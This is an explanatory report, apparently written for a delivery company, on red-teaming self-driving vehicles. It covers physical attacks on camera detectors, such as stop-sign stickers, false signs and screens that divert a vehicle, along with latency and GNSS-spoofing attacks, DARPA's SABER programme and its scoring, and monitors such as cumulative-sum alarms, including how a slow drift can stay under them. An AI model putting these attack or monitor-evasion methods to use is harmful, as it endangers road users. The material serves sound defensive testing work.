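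The researchers used three published attacks, each designed with two different substitute models, giving 30 combinations. They ran each combination three times on an empty rooftop car park, at 5 mph (8 km/h) from about 50 metres away, on sunny afternoons with measured light levels. Two combinations worked every time, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the papers that introduced the attacks.

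The earlier scores did not predict which attacks would work. One of the two successful attacks had originally fooled unfamiliar models only 18.9 per cent of the time, while the attack with the best original score, 89.8 per cent, did not work on any car. The low average should give a delivery company little reassurance, because its own vehicle could be like the one that failed.

Three runs also leave a lot of uncertainty, because an attack that works 63 per cent of the time would fail in all three about 5 per cent of the time. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign to its driver when it should have. They did not test whether a car would brake.

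The low success rate may be partly because many of the cars remember signs. The researchers showed a sign to each stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still remembered it in every trial, whereas an ordinary tracker usually forgets an object within three seconds. But memory can't explain the whole pattern, because the car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled had memory.

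### How memory changes the odds

Suppose a stop sign is in view for 50 frames, or five seconds at the delivery vehicle's processing rate, and the vehicle remembers any sign it detects even once. An attack hides the sign in 95 per cent of frames, and each frame is independent of the others. The probability that the sign stays hidden throughout is

0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077

or about 8 per cent. Now suppose the attacker wants the vehicle to see a sign that isn't there, and the false sign works in only 5 per cent of frames. The probability that it works at least once is

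1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.923

or about 92 per cent. Memory turns a strong hiding attack into a weak one, and a weak false sign into a strong one.

These figures depend heavily on the rule for remembering a sign. If the vehicle needs three detections in a row, as the delivery vehicle's tracker does, a detector that finds the sign in 5 per cent of frames has about a 0.6 per cent chance of producing them. The hiding attack then succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time, and the false sign almost never succeeds.

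Real frames aren't independent either, because neighbouring images look alike. Wang, Xie and colleagues allow for this by dividing the approach into stretches just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and multiplying the attack's success rates across them. If memorising takes one second, the 50 frames form five stretches, so the hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, and the false sign with probability 23 per cent.

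They applied this method to printed signs filmed outdoors. One hiding attack fooled its detector in 56.8 per cent of frames on average, but its estimated success rate against a system with memory was only 6.6 per cent, mainly because it was weak between 5 and 15 metres. Of two other attacks, both from one earlier paper, the hiding attack scored 45.1 per cent and the false sign 87.6 per cent. The delivery vehicle's tests should therefore include false signs, although the stop-sign requirement covers only hidden ones. The team also needs to find out exactly when its vehicle stores a sign in memory and when it drops it, and to record the sequence of detections as well as the average.

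### A diverted journey without a crash

Some attacks do their harm while the vehicle appears to drive normally. In *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker tries to lead the target vehicle to a destination the attacker has chosen. The attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of the target with a screen on the back of their own vehicle. A rear camera tracks how the target responds, and software switches the screen between patterns that steer the target left, right or straight on.

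In simulation, the researchers tried 39 diversions, each with one to three junctions, against two driving models. They counted a diversion as successful if the target vehicle came within 6 metres of the chosen destination before a time limit. Against both models, 34 of the 39 succeeded. In a comparison using one of the models, the diverted vehicle ran no red lights and braked hard less often than when it drove the same routes without an attack. It failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs, but a test that counted only collisions and red-light violations would have recorded no faults.

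An attacker who diverts the delivery vehicle could steal its parcels. The team should record whether the vehicle reaches the right address and, if it leaves its route, how far it travels before the software or the operator detects the diversion.

The result may not apply directly to the delivery vehicle. Both models used a single network to turn camera images into a planned path, whereas the delivery vehicle has a separate planner and checks its position with LiDAR. In the main tests, the attacker also had access to the driving model or a similar one. The physical test used a small robot car indoors, with a phone as the screen. The patterns turned its steering in the intended direction most of the time, but the car was programmed only to drive straight and was not following a route.

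Some attacks failed because the simulator crashed, and others because of traffic-light timing or narrow roads, so the failures don't all show that the target resisted. On one route tested under 14 combinations of weather and light, the attack fell short in two with heavy rain and one with a low sun that changed the pattern's colours.

### Attacks that slow processing

A detector can identify an object correctly but too late. *SlowTrack* (2023) describes an attack that delays the detector and tracker by adding many false candidate objects to the camera image for them to process. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that the attack made a simulated vehicle crash in about 95 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for earlier attacks. But the attack altered the images digitally, and its designers said it was unclear whether it would work in the physical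 world.

Later work tested attacks under more realistic conditions. *SlowPerception* (2024) used projected patterns, and the survey reports a delay of 2.5 seconds in physical tests and a collision rate of 97 per cent, again in simulation. Muller, Song and colleagues, in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Perception* (2025), increased the number of detected objects by 506 per cent on average and delayed perception by up to 8.1 seconds. The delivery vehicle travels 25 metres in 2.5 seconds, more than its 18-metre safety margin.

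Delays of a fraction of a second can matter. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports closed-loop tests in which the simulated vehicle completed at least 91 per cent of its routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay. With 200 milliseconds, it completed at most about 8 per cent and collided in at least 83 per cent. The system in *SWIFT* (2026) degraded more slowly, with a driving score of 75.6 at 100 milliseconds, 50.2 at 500 and 11.3 at 1,000. Because the delay at which driving becomes unsafe differs between systems, the team has to measure it for its own vehicle.

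Some driving software processes LiDAR data too slowly even without an attack. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) measured LiDAR obstacle detection in Apollo and Autoware. It took an average of 116 and 128 milliseconds per frame, respectively, but a system running at ten frames a second has only 100 milliseconds for each. They then made small changes to recorded LiDAR data, such as adding noise beside obstacles or moving obstacles closer together, which increased the average processing time by up to 11.5 milliseconds and the share of dropped frames by 9 per cent.

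The effect of such a delay depends on how the software handles late frames. Suppose the delivery vehicle's LiDAR detector normally takes 95 milliseconds per frame, and an attack adds 11.5 milliseconds. If the software discards every result that takes longer than 100 milliseconds, the vehicle loses all its LiDAR detections. If the software instead finishes each frame and then moves on to the newest one, it still processes 9.4 frames a second and skips only about 6 per cent.

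### Recorded data

The cheapest tests replay recordings from the vehicle's sensors through its software, with the attack added. The recordings contain real images and sensor noise, and the team can try thousands of attack patterns overnight to see at which distances each one works. These tests can't show what the vehicle would do next, because the recorded vehicle keeps moving as it did originally even if the software commands the brakes.

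Replay can also hide timing problems. Pham and colleagues ran detectors outside a complete driving system, where slow processing did not cause any frames to drop, so they had to calculate which frames a real vehicle would have lost. The team should replay data at its original speed and apply the vehicle's rule for late frames.

Before using the results in the next stage, the team can print a few of the patterns and film them during a real approach. If a digitally added pattern hides the sign at 15 to 20 metres but the printed version does not, the digital version probably has the wrong colours, blur or lighting. The team should correct it and repeat the replay.

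### Closed-loop simulation

A simulator generates the scene, the vehicle's software reacts to it, and the scene changes in response. The team can cause collisions safely, repeat a run exactly and vary one condition at a time. Shen, Wang and colleagues relied mainly on simulation partly because a research vehicle can cost about $250,000. The main weakness of simulation is its simulated sensors. An artificial camera image may lack the glare and noise of a real one, and a simulated LiDAR may lack the defences of a real one. The altered traffic cone that escaped both camera and LiDAR detection, for example, caused collisions only in simulation.

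To check their simulator, Shen, Wang and colleagues compared its stop-sign detections under attack with those from 20 real drives. The correlation averaged 0.75 and was never below 0.62, which they considered good enough for security tests of this kind. But correlation measures only whether two sets of results rise and fall together. If the simulator always produced half the real detection rate, the correlation would be perfect and the braking could still be wrong. For the delivery vehicle, a better check would be to compare simulated and real drives on the distance at which the tracker confirms the sign and the point at which the vehicle stops.

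Wang, Luo and colleagues avoided artificial images by using detection rates from real footage in their simulation. However, they removed detections at random, and real misses often come in runs. Suppose a tracker drops a sign after six misses in a row, and an attack causes misses in 60 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that any given six consecutive frames are all misses is about 5 per cent. If the attack instead causes six consecutive misses in every ten frames, the tracker drops the sign every time. Replaying the actual sequence of hits and misses avoids this error.

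The team should also count runs in which the simulator crashes separately and repeat them, since they are neither successful attacks nor successful defences.

### Hardware in the loop

In this laboratory test, the vehicle's real computer, internal network and brake controller run on a bench while a simulator supplies sensor data in real time. The team can measure how long processing takes on the computer that will drive the vehicle, including when it is hot or when several programs need the processor at once. The bench is also well suited to testing false satellite positions and altered timestamps, because the team can send them through a cable without affecting anyone else's receiver.

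Simulated data usually enters the system after the sensor. That bypasses the camera's infrared filter and the LiDAR's pulse fingerprinting, so an attack can look more effective than it is. Separate tests that aim light or radio signals at the real sensors in a closed room can show how much of the attack gets through.

The team can run the same scenarios on the bench and in the earlier simulation, and compare the time from a pedestrian's appearance to the brake command. It should compare the slowest runs as well as the average, because an attacker will try to cause slow runs. Then it can compare the bench with an ordinary braking test on the track. If the bench predicts that the vehicle will start braking 12 metres from a dummy, and it starts at 10.5 metres, the bench is missing 0.15 seconds of delay.

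### The test track

Only a test with the complete vehicle can show that an attack still works after printing, in sunlight, under vibration and against real sensors, and that it then makes the vehicle do something dangerous. For this test, the team needs soft dummy targets, a closed site and a person who can stop the vehicle without relying on its software.

Some track tests examine only a component. Sato and colleagues, for example, ran their 60 km/h LiDAR tests with a human driver. A track test covers the whole system only if the delivery vehicle's own software is in control.

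Track tests are slow, and they cover only the weather on the day and the roads on the site. Before each test, the team should record the simulator's prediction. If the vehicle fails where the simulator predicted a safe stop, the team should find the cause, correct the simulator and rerun the affected tests. The team can also compare detection and braking distances on the track and on public streets, without any attack, to check whether track results are likely to hold on those streets. A red team can then run a field exercise to look for attacks that the test plan left out.

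### A test matrix for the delivery vehicle

The test matrix should include timing, calibration and weather because each can turn a harmless error into a dangerous one. The team could test added delays of 0, 50, 100 and 200 milliseconds, and rotate the LiDAR's recorded orientation by 0, 0.5 and 1 degree. Weather affects braking as well as the sensors. If a wet road reduces deceleration from 5 to 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 16.7 metres to stop instead of 10, so an attack can succeed without working at such close range.

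With two speeds, day and night, and dry, wet and foggy conditions, these settings give 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3, or 144 combinations. Testing ten sticker patterns ten times each in every combination would take 14,400 simulated approaches, or 40 hours on one computer at ten seconds per approach. The team can then test the worst combinations on the bench and the track, along with a few chosen at random in case the simulator's ranking is wrong.

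The stop-sign requirement allows at most one failure in 100 approaches. A vehicle that failed exactly that often would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 approaches without a failure, so the team needs roughly 300 approaches without a failure to be reasonably confident that the vehicle meets the requirement. If one approach fails, the team needs about 473 in total. At three minutes each, 300 approaches take 15 hours of track time.

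| Test | Main variables | Simulation | Hardware in the loop | Track | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | All of the above | 3,000 hours of driving | 100 hours | 50 approaches | Missed sign or pedestrian, or more needless stops than allowed |
| Stickers on a stop sign | Speed, light, weather, delay | 10 patterns in all 144 combinations | Worst 3 patterns with added delay | 300 approaches with the worst pattern | Vehicle crosses the line without stopping |
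| False stop sign | Speed, light, time in view | 10 designs, each shown for 0.1 to 5 seconds | Worst 3 designs | 50 approaches | Needless stop |
| Pedestrian hidden from the LiDAR | LiDAR direction, fog, speed | All combinations | Worst 5 combinations | 50 approaches to a soft dummy | Vehicle hits the dummy |
| Scene that slows the detector | Number of objects, computer temperature | All four delays | Measure the real delay | 50 approaches to a soft dummy | Braking starts too late to stop |
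| Slow position spoofing | Quality of LiDAR positioning, clock error | 600 attacks | 600 attacks through a cable | 30 attacks through a cable | A wheel leaves the lane |
| Screen on the vehicle ahead | Junction layout, rain, low sun | 40 routes | Worst 5 routes | 20 junctions | Vehicle leaves its planned route |

The 600 spoofing attacks correspond to the limit of one failure in 200, by the same calculation. The track tests are too few to establish rates that low. Fifty approaches without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about 6 per cent, so the track tests are mainly useful for checking whether the simulator and the bench predicted the vehicle's behaviour correctly.

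## Running a red-team exercise in the field

The test matrix covers only attacks that the delivery company's team has thought of. In a field exercise, the red team chooses its own methods, in surroundings like those where the vehicle will work. It can also combine methods that the matrix tests separately. For example, it might copy the camera's detector from a maintenance laptop, use the copy to design a board that hides a dummy pedestrian, and jam the radar so that only the LiDAR can detect the dummy.

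Armed forces have already run field trials of this kind. In TORVICE, a trial in South Australia from 4 September to 5 October 2023, Australia attacked British and American driverless vehicles. Janes (2024) lists two Viking robotic vehicles from the UK, and a Jeep and two Ford Raptors from the US. The vehicles carried no weapons, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024). The UK government reported that they drove missions such as scouting a route while Australian scientists attacked them with lasers, interference with positioning and electronic warfare (the use of radio and other electromagnetic signals to disrupt equipment). Attackers from another country were less likely to share the vehicle builders' assumptions.

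### Authority and safety rules

Planning starts with written rules of engagement between the red team and the host, the organisation whose system the team will attack. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, recommend borrowing this practice from ordinary cybersecurity. The rules set out the scope, the threat model, the legal terms and the actions the red team must never take. The host also gives legal protection to red-team members who stay within the rules.

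The delivery company can authorise attacks only on what it owns. If the red team wants to enter the labelling contractor's database, the contractor has to agree too. The exercise keeps the precautions from the track tests, and might add these safety rules:

- The safety officer who can stop the vehicle belongs to neither team, and the red team may not attack the stop control.
- False satellite signals enter the receiver only through a cable.
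- Laser light stays within eye-safety limits.
- The red team attacks a copy of the update server, never the one that serves the working fleet.

The safety officer needs to know about every attack in advance. Depot staff and remote operators could be told only the week of the exercise, so that the exercise also tests whether they notice the attacks. One manager should have a live log of the red team's actions, in case a real intruder breaks in that week and is mistaken for the red team.

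### Access and skills

A red team that knows nothing about the vehicle may spend most of the week finding out how it works. A team with full knowledge reaches the worst attacks sooner, but the host learns less about how hard those attacks would be for an outsider. The exercise can cover both cases if the team starts with the least access and receives more each day. The order matters because people can't forget what they have learned.

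The team needs people who can attack machine-learning models, break into networks, work with radio signals and make objects that survive wind and rain. It also needs someone who understands the planner and brakes. Specialists rarely have all these skills. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described scanning a system for ordinary weaknesses or exploiting them.

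### Baseline runs and records

The team has to measure how the vehicle performs without an attack, under the same conditions as the attacked runs. Suppose it averages 8 m/s on a dry morning and 6 m/s in afternoon rain, and an attack during the rain slows it to 3 m/s. If the team compares the attacked run with the morning runs, the attack appears to cut the speed by 62.5 per cent, but part of that drop is due to the rain. Compared with normal runs in the rain, the drop is 50 per cent. Alternating attacked and normal runs through the day avoids this mistake.

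For each run, the team should save the raw sensor data, each sensor's detections, the fused result, the planner's decisions and the brake commands. It also needs video, an independent measurement of the vehicle's position, and the times when the attack equipment was on. All the clocks must be synchronized so the team can tell where the vehicle was when each attack began.

The record should also include failed attacks and the hours and money spent on each attempt. Those figures can replace some of the guesses in the company's feasibility scores.

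### A report the builders can act on

In cybersecurity practice, as Sinha and colleagues describe it, the red team demonstrates a weakness and argues fairly for its importance, and the host works with the team on a remedy. A finding has to contain enough detail for an engineer to repeat the attack. This invented one concerns the delivery vehicle:

| Part of the finding | Example |
|---|---|
| Attack | Printed board beside a dummy pedestrian, with empty radar data to represent jamming |
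| Access and effort | Roadside access and a substitute for the camera's detector; four days and $900 |
| Conditions | 10 m/s, wet road, dusk |
| Effect on components | The camera missed the dummy until it was 12 to 20 metres away; the radar reported nothing |
| Effect on the vehicle | It hit the dummy in 3 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 without the attack |
| Cause | Only the LiDAR detected the dummy early enough, and fusion needs two sensors |
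| Proposed change | Slow to 5 m/s when one sensor reports an obstacle |
| Next step | The fusion engineers make the change and the red team repeats the runs within a month |

The proposed change leaves the camera's weakness in place. Sinha and colleagues note that many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, so they advise hosts to add protection around the model and make attacks harder to carry out. They also suggest reporting such a weakness as a class, with each working attack listed as a separate case. Otherwise the builders might block one printed pattern and consider the weakness fixed.

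The rules of engagement should also settle who tells the suppliers about any weaknesses found and when anyone may publish them. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its language models. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

### DARPA's SABER programme

The eight attack points used earlier to check the delivery vehicle's map come from SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a DARPA programme. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. Bastian, the programme's manager, wants to find out whether a red team that combines physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic-warfare methods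 can assess military systems better than a team without them.

The programme has two series of experiments on systems that other teams have already built:

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Cross terrain to a destination | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Main measure | Average speed | Mission success rate |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, satellite positioning, LiDAR and radar | Cameras and possibly thermal imaging |
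| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

Each series lasts nine months, with week-long experiments in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline for the new tools that contractors develop for later experiments. A government team plans the exercises and carries out the attacks with the contractors' help, while the builders supply the systems.

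The red team has to gain access itself. In the programme's announcement, Bastian rules out giving it passwords, planting backdoors for it or handing over model parameters before an attack. However, the amount of information it receives will vary. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the experiments will cover white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last apparently meaning no access to the model at all. Comparing the results should show how much inside knowledge helps an attacker.

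DARPA also tells bidders to plan for several sensors and not to expect any exchange with the builders during the runs. The builders may or may not retrain on data the red team has poisoned, which is realistic because a real attacker couldn't force them to use it either. Bastian gives the example of a poisoned model that gets worse in one environment but still performs well on test ranges. An exercise held only on a range could miss this kind of poisoning.

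SABER covers only attacks that affect the AI. The red team is allowed to break into a computer and change the model so that the vehicle steers wrongly, but not to take over the steering directly. The US military already has procedures for testing ordinary cybersecurity.

### The effectiveness score

SABER measures the red team with a score, R:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is its cost, both scaled from 0 to 1. The weights θ add up to 1. A more damaging, faster or cheaper attack scores higher.

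Suppose an attack slows a ground vehicle from 8 to 2 m/s, so P is 2/8, or 0.25. If T is 0.4, C is 0.3 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, then

R = 1 / (0.125 + 0.1 + 0.075) = 3.33

DARPA wants the score to rise 10 per cent above the baseline in month three, 20 per cent in month six and 40 per cent in month nine. If the baseline were 3.33, the month-six target would be 4.0. The red team could reach it by slowing the vehicle further, to 1.2 m/s, or by leaving the vehicle at 2 m/s and halving the time the attack takes. A faster attack is an improvement for the red team, but the score alone doesn't show whether the vehicle did worse.

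The weights can also give very different attacks the same score. With the same weights, an attack that costs almost nothing, takes almost no time and has no effect scores 2. So does an attack that stops the vehicle completely but uses all the time and money allowed. Raising the weight on performance to 0.8, with 0.1 each for time and cost, changes the first attack's score to 1.25 and the second's to 5. The weights may differ between the vehicle and the drone, in which case their scores won't be comparable.

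Bastian's slides mistakenly list a drone's mission failure rate as its performance under attack. Suppose a drone normally completes 90 per cent of its missions, and 30 per cent under attack. Dividing the success rate under attack by the normal success rate gives P = 0.33. Using the failure rate under attack instead gives 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. If the attack made every mission fail, P calculated this way would rise to 1.11, and the score would fall as the attack became more effective. The announcement, issued on the same day, defines P as a ratio between 0 and 1 and describes the aim as lowering the success rate, which is consistent with the formula.

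The slides also call 1/R a proxy for operational security risk. But 1/R falls as attacks become cheaper and more damaging, so a low value means high risk.

Average speed also has limits as a measure of harm. An attack that hides a ditch might leave the vehicle travelling at 8 m/s until it falls in. A vehicle that slows down because its sensors disagree may be doing the right thing, yet the lost speed counts as a success for the attacker.

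### Contracts and results so far

DARPA had published no results from SABER by early December 2026. *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports contracts of $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin and $3.9 million for BAE Systems. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

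Lockheed Martin's contract runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov (2026). If the programme's 24 months began on the same date, the ground-vehicle series runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone series from March to November 2027. On that schedule, the first three of the four ground-vehicle experiments should have taken place by now. DARPA may never publish the full results, because the exercises require Secret clearance and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything.

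In October 2026, four ground vehicles from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, scouted for simulated enemy forces at Fort Knox in Kentucky, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. One bidder's question about SABER had assumed that RACER vehicles would be SABER's targets, and DARPA's reply didn't correct this. But the demonstration was about what the vehicles could do, and the article mentions no attacks on them, so it doesn't fill the gap. DARPA's public programme page, *SABER*, still describes the operational risks as largely unknown.

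### The criticism that red teams test only the model

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI red teams look for flaws in individual models and neglect the systems, people and organisations around them. They want red teaming to cover a system's whole life, from the first decision to use AI to the system's retirement. On this view, a team that waits for a finished product misses the chance to question the assumptions behind it.

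Their criticism is about generative AI, such as chatbots, but it also applies to sensor-based machines. Shen, Wang and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the research on AI security in driverless vehicles tested only a component. Bastian makes the same complaint about military AI in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, saying that attention has been "overly focused on the model".

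SABER meets part of the criticism because its red team can attack the surroundings, sensors, data and training process as well as the model. However, it starts with existing systems, and improving their defences is outside its scope, although the builders will receive feedback. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming is only for show unless someone tracks each problem, fixes it and checks that the fix has not caused another.

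Some specialists argue for keeping AI red teaming separate from cybersecurity red teaming, because AI differs from ordinary software and cybersecurity procedures could impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether or not it involves the AI. Their argument is stronger for a vehicle on a public road. Separate model tests are still worth running, but the team must then check whether an attacker would need any of the patterns those tests produce.

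### What a civilian operator can copy

The three SABER contracts with published values add up to about $12.6 million, far beyond the budget of a small delivery company. The company can still copy the programme's structure, with one vehicle, a closed site and a team of four or five people for a week:

| Day | Access | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public information only | Normal runs, then crude attacks such as a covered sign, a dirty lens or a badly placed mirror |
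| 2 | Roadside access and a substitute for the camera's detector | Printed patterns and false signs |
| 3 | A depot employee's login | Altered calibration files, maps and timestamps on the test vehicle |
| 4 | Full knowledge of the software | Combined attacks, including false positions sent through a cable |
| 5 | Full knowledge of the software | Repeat the worst attacks, alternating with normal runs, and agree who will fix what |

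Crude attacks come first because they need little preparation and an ordinary vandal could carry them out. The company can borrow a network specialist from its IT supplier and may find a university group with the equipment for LiDAR attacks. If it can't find one, its report should list LiDAR spoofing as untested.

The company doesn't need to calculate R. It can report damage, time and cost separately, which is simpler and avoids arguments over weights. It could define P as the share of deliveries completed under attack divided by the share completed normally. If the vehicle completes 19 of 20 deliveries normally and 15 of 20 under attack, P is 0.79. The company also needs to count collisions, missed stops and lane departures separately, because a vehicle can run a stop sign and still deliver the parcel. These runs can reveal a dangerous failure, but there are too few of them to show that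 such failures are rare.

SABER's repeated experiments may be the most useful part to copy. A second, shorter exercise after the repairs would show whether they work, and the company could run another after each major software change. It can also follow Majumdar and colleagues' advice to start early, before it has a vehicle to test. Drivers, depot staff and engineers could spend an afternoon with the system map, trying to plan a theft or a crash. This costs almost nothing and could change the design while changes are still cheap.

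## Designing monitoring that can detect an attack

A red-team exercise lasts a week, but the vehicle may then drive for years with weaknesses that nobody found or could fix. Monitoring software has to detect when someone exploits them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensor data, the surrounding conditions, the flow of data, the model (including its processing time) and its outputs. The DoD guide requires a monitoring strategy for military AI systems, though an official can accept the risk of not monitoring a system if they record and justify the decision.

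### What to watch at each layer

| Layer | Signal | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal quality | Satellite signal strength, radar noise, scattered LiDAR points, image blur | Jamming, flooding, a dirty or shaken camera | A false signal of normal strength; a printed patch |
| Agreement between sensors | Differences in the distance, size and position of an object | Most attacks on one sensor | False data that agree; an object hidden from every sensor |
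| Innovations | Innovations taken one at a time and added up | Sudden jumps and steady drift | Very slow drift |
| Unfamiliar inputs | How far an image differs from the training images | Strange scenes and some crude attacks | Attacks designed to look ordinary to the detector |
| Model confidence | Scores that fall or flicker | Weak attacks and difficult scenes | Confident mistakes |
| Planner behaviour | Hard braking with no confirmed obstacle; leaving the route | Phantoms and diversions | A hidden pedestrian, because driving on looks normal |
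| Software integrity | Hashes of the model, map and calibration files; processing time | Altered files and attacks that slow the detector | A model that someone poisoned before its release |
| Fleet patterns | The same odd event at one place or after one update | Roadside attacks and bad updates | A single attack on one vehicle |

Some signals work only in certain conditions. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) describes a spoofing check that looks for unexpected changes in the drift of a satellite receiver's clock and adds up the evidence over several updates. The analysis assumes a stationary receiver, so the delivery vehicle could use the check while parked but would need a different version while driving.

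Data from a whole fleet can reveal attacks that look like ordinary errors in any one vehicle's data. Suppose a vehicle brakes needlessly in 1 of every 200 passes through a junction. If 20 vehicles pass through in a day, the chance that three or more brake needlessly is about 1 in 7,500. An operator whose fleet uses 1,000 such junctions would see a cluster like this by chance about once a week, so a cluster is worth investigating but doesn't prove an attack.

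Comparing devices works less well when the attacker controls many of them. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) tested a check on a city's pedestrian sensors based on the fact that people don't vanish between one sensor and the next. The check always limited the damage, but its benefit shrank steadily as the attacker's share of the sensors rose from 1.7 per cent (one device) to 34.5 per cent (20 devices). Because a malicious update could reach the whole delivery fleet, the operator should keep a few vehicles on the old version for comparison.

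### A cumulative-sum alarm for slow drift

Monitors that check innovations one at a time raise no alarm during a slow drift until the error is large, according to *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025). A cumulative-sum alarm adds up small errors in the same direction.

Let z be the innovation to one side of the vehicle, divided by its standard deviation. Without an attack, z averages 0. Suppose that an attack raises the average to μ and that the noise follows a normal distribution. Each reading is then more or less likely under attack than in normal driving, and the logarithm of that ratio is

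μz − μ²/2 = μ(z − μ/2)

Adding these logarithms gives the total evidence for an attack. Because an attack can start at any time, the monitor resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. Dividing by μ gives a simple rule:

new sum = max(0, old sum + z − k)

Here k, the allowance, equals μ/2. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a threshold h. An allowance of 1 is best for detecting an attack that shifts the innovation by two standard deviations, though the test also detects larger shifts.

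In the drift attack described earlier, each satellite reading is 1.5 metres to one side and the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, so z is 3. With an allowance of 1, each reading adds 2 to the sum. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds the threshold of 8, which happens on the fifth update, when it reaches 10. By then the position estimate, which has moved 0.3 metres per update, is wrong by about 1.5 metres.

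That may be too late, since Shen and colleagues put the error needed to leave a local road at 0.9 metres. Lowering the threshold to 4 would make the alarm sound on the third update, when the error reaches 0.9 metres, but it would also cause many more false alarms. For independent, normally distributed noise and an allowance of 1, a standard approximation gives

updates between false alarms ≈ (e²ᵇ − 2b − 1) / 2, where b = h + 1.166

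With one update a second, a threshold of 8 gives a false alarm about every 12,700 hours, and a threshold of 4 about every 4.3 hours. These figures are for one direction, and the monitor needs a separate sum for each direction it watches.

*GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) points out that innovations also grow without an attack, when satellite signals are weak or reflect off buildings. If a street of tall buildings raises the average of z to 1, the allowance only just cancels it, and random noise alone makes the sum cross 8 about once every 84 updates. An attacker can also keep the average of z at 1. The estimate then moves 0.1 metres per update, and if nothing corrects it, the error averages about 8.4 metres by the time the alarm sounds.

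*High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) tested a more elaborate detector on recordings from vehicles. The detector compares the movement between satellite positions with the movement inferred from other sensors, keeps a running sum of the excess and passes it to a neural network. An alarm counts only if it persists for several steps. The detector identified 85 per cent of the spoofed samples and gave its first alarm after 3.5 seconds. Without the running sum, it identified only 12 per cent of the samples, missed half of the attacks and took 166 seconds to give its first alarm.

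The detector did less well on unfamiliar recordings. Its false-positive rate was 0.3 per cent on data like its training data, but 1.3 and 12.7 per cent on two other sets. It took an average of 19 and 35 seconds to detect attacks in those sets. At 10 metres per second, the delivery vehicle travels 350 metres in 35 seconds. On the last set, which contained only two attacks, a detector based on a Kalman filter took 25.5 seconds on average and gave no false alarms. The results are good evidence for adding up errors over time, but weaker evidence that the neural network is worth its complexity. Sabir and colleagues assume that the attacker does not interfere with the motion sensors.

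### False alarms and rare attacks

Suppose a monitor checks the delivery vehicle ten times a second and gives a false alarm in 1 check out of 10,000. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it produces 3.6 false alarms an hour. Eight such monitors would produce about 29.

Requiring three alarms in a row removes most false alarms. If an attack begins just after one check, the monitor confirms it three checks later, after 0.3 seconds. The vehicle travels 3 metres in that time, which uses one-sixth of its 18-metre safety margin.

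Glare or a cloud of spray usually lasts for several frames, so false alarms are not independent. If each false alarm has an even chance of continuing into the next check, the 3.6 false alarms an hour form 1.8 separate episodes, and a quarter of these last at least three checks. The operator would then get a confirmed false alarm about every 2.2 hours. If false alarms were independent, three would occur in a row about once in 28 million hours.

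The team can also work backwards from how many needless stops the operator can accept. The earlier example requirement allowed one in 1,000 hours, or 36 million checks. A monitor that can stop the vehicle based on a single check must therefore raise no more than one false alarm in 36 million checks. An alarm that only slows the vehicle or saves a recording can be much more sensitive.

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose someone attacks 1 trip in 10,000, and the detector is right 99 per cent of the time for both attacked and normal trips. In a million trips:

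- 100 are attacked, and the detector gives an alarm on 99 of them.
- 999,900 are normal, and the detector gives a false alarm on 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are genuine, so about 99 per cent are false. If the detector were right 99.9 per cent of the time, 91 per cent of its alarms would still be false. Adding a second detector and requiring both to give an alarm works better. If each is right 99 per cent of the time and they fail independently, about half of the alarms are genuine. But fog could trigger both detectors, so they may not fail independently. Requiring both alarms also means that an attacker needs to evade only one detector.

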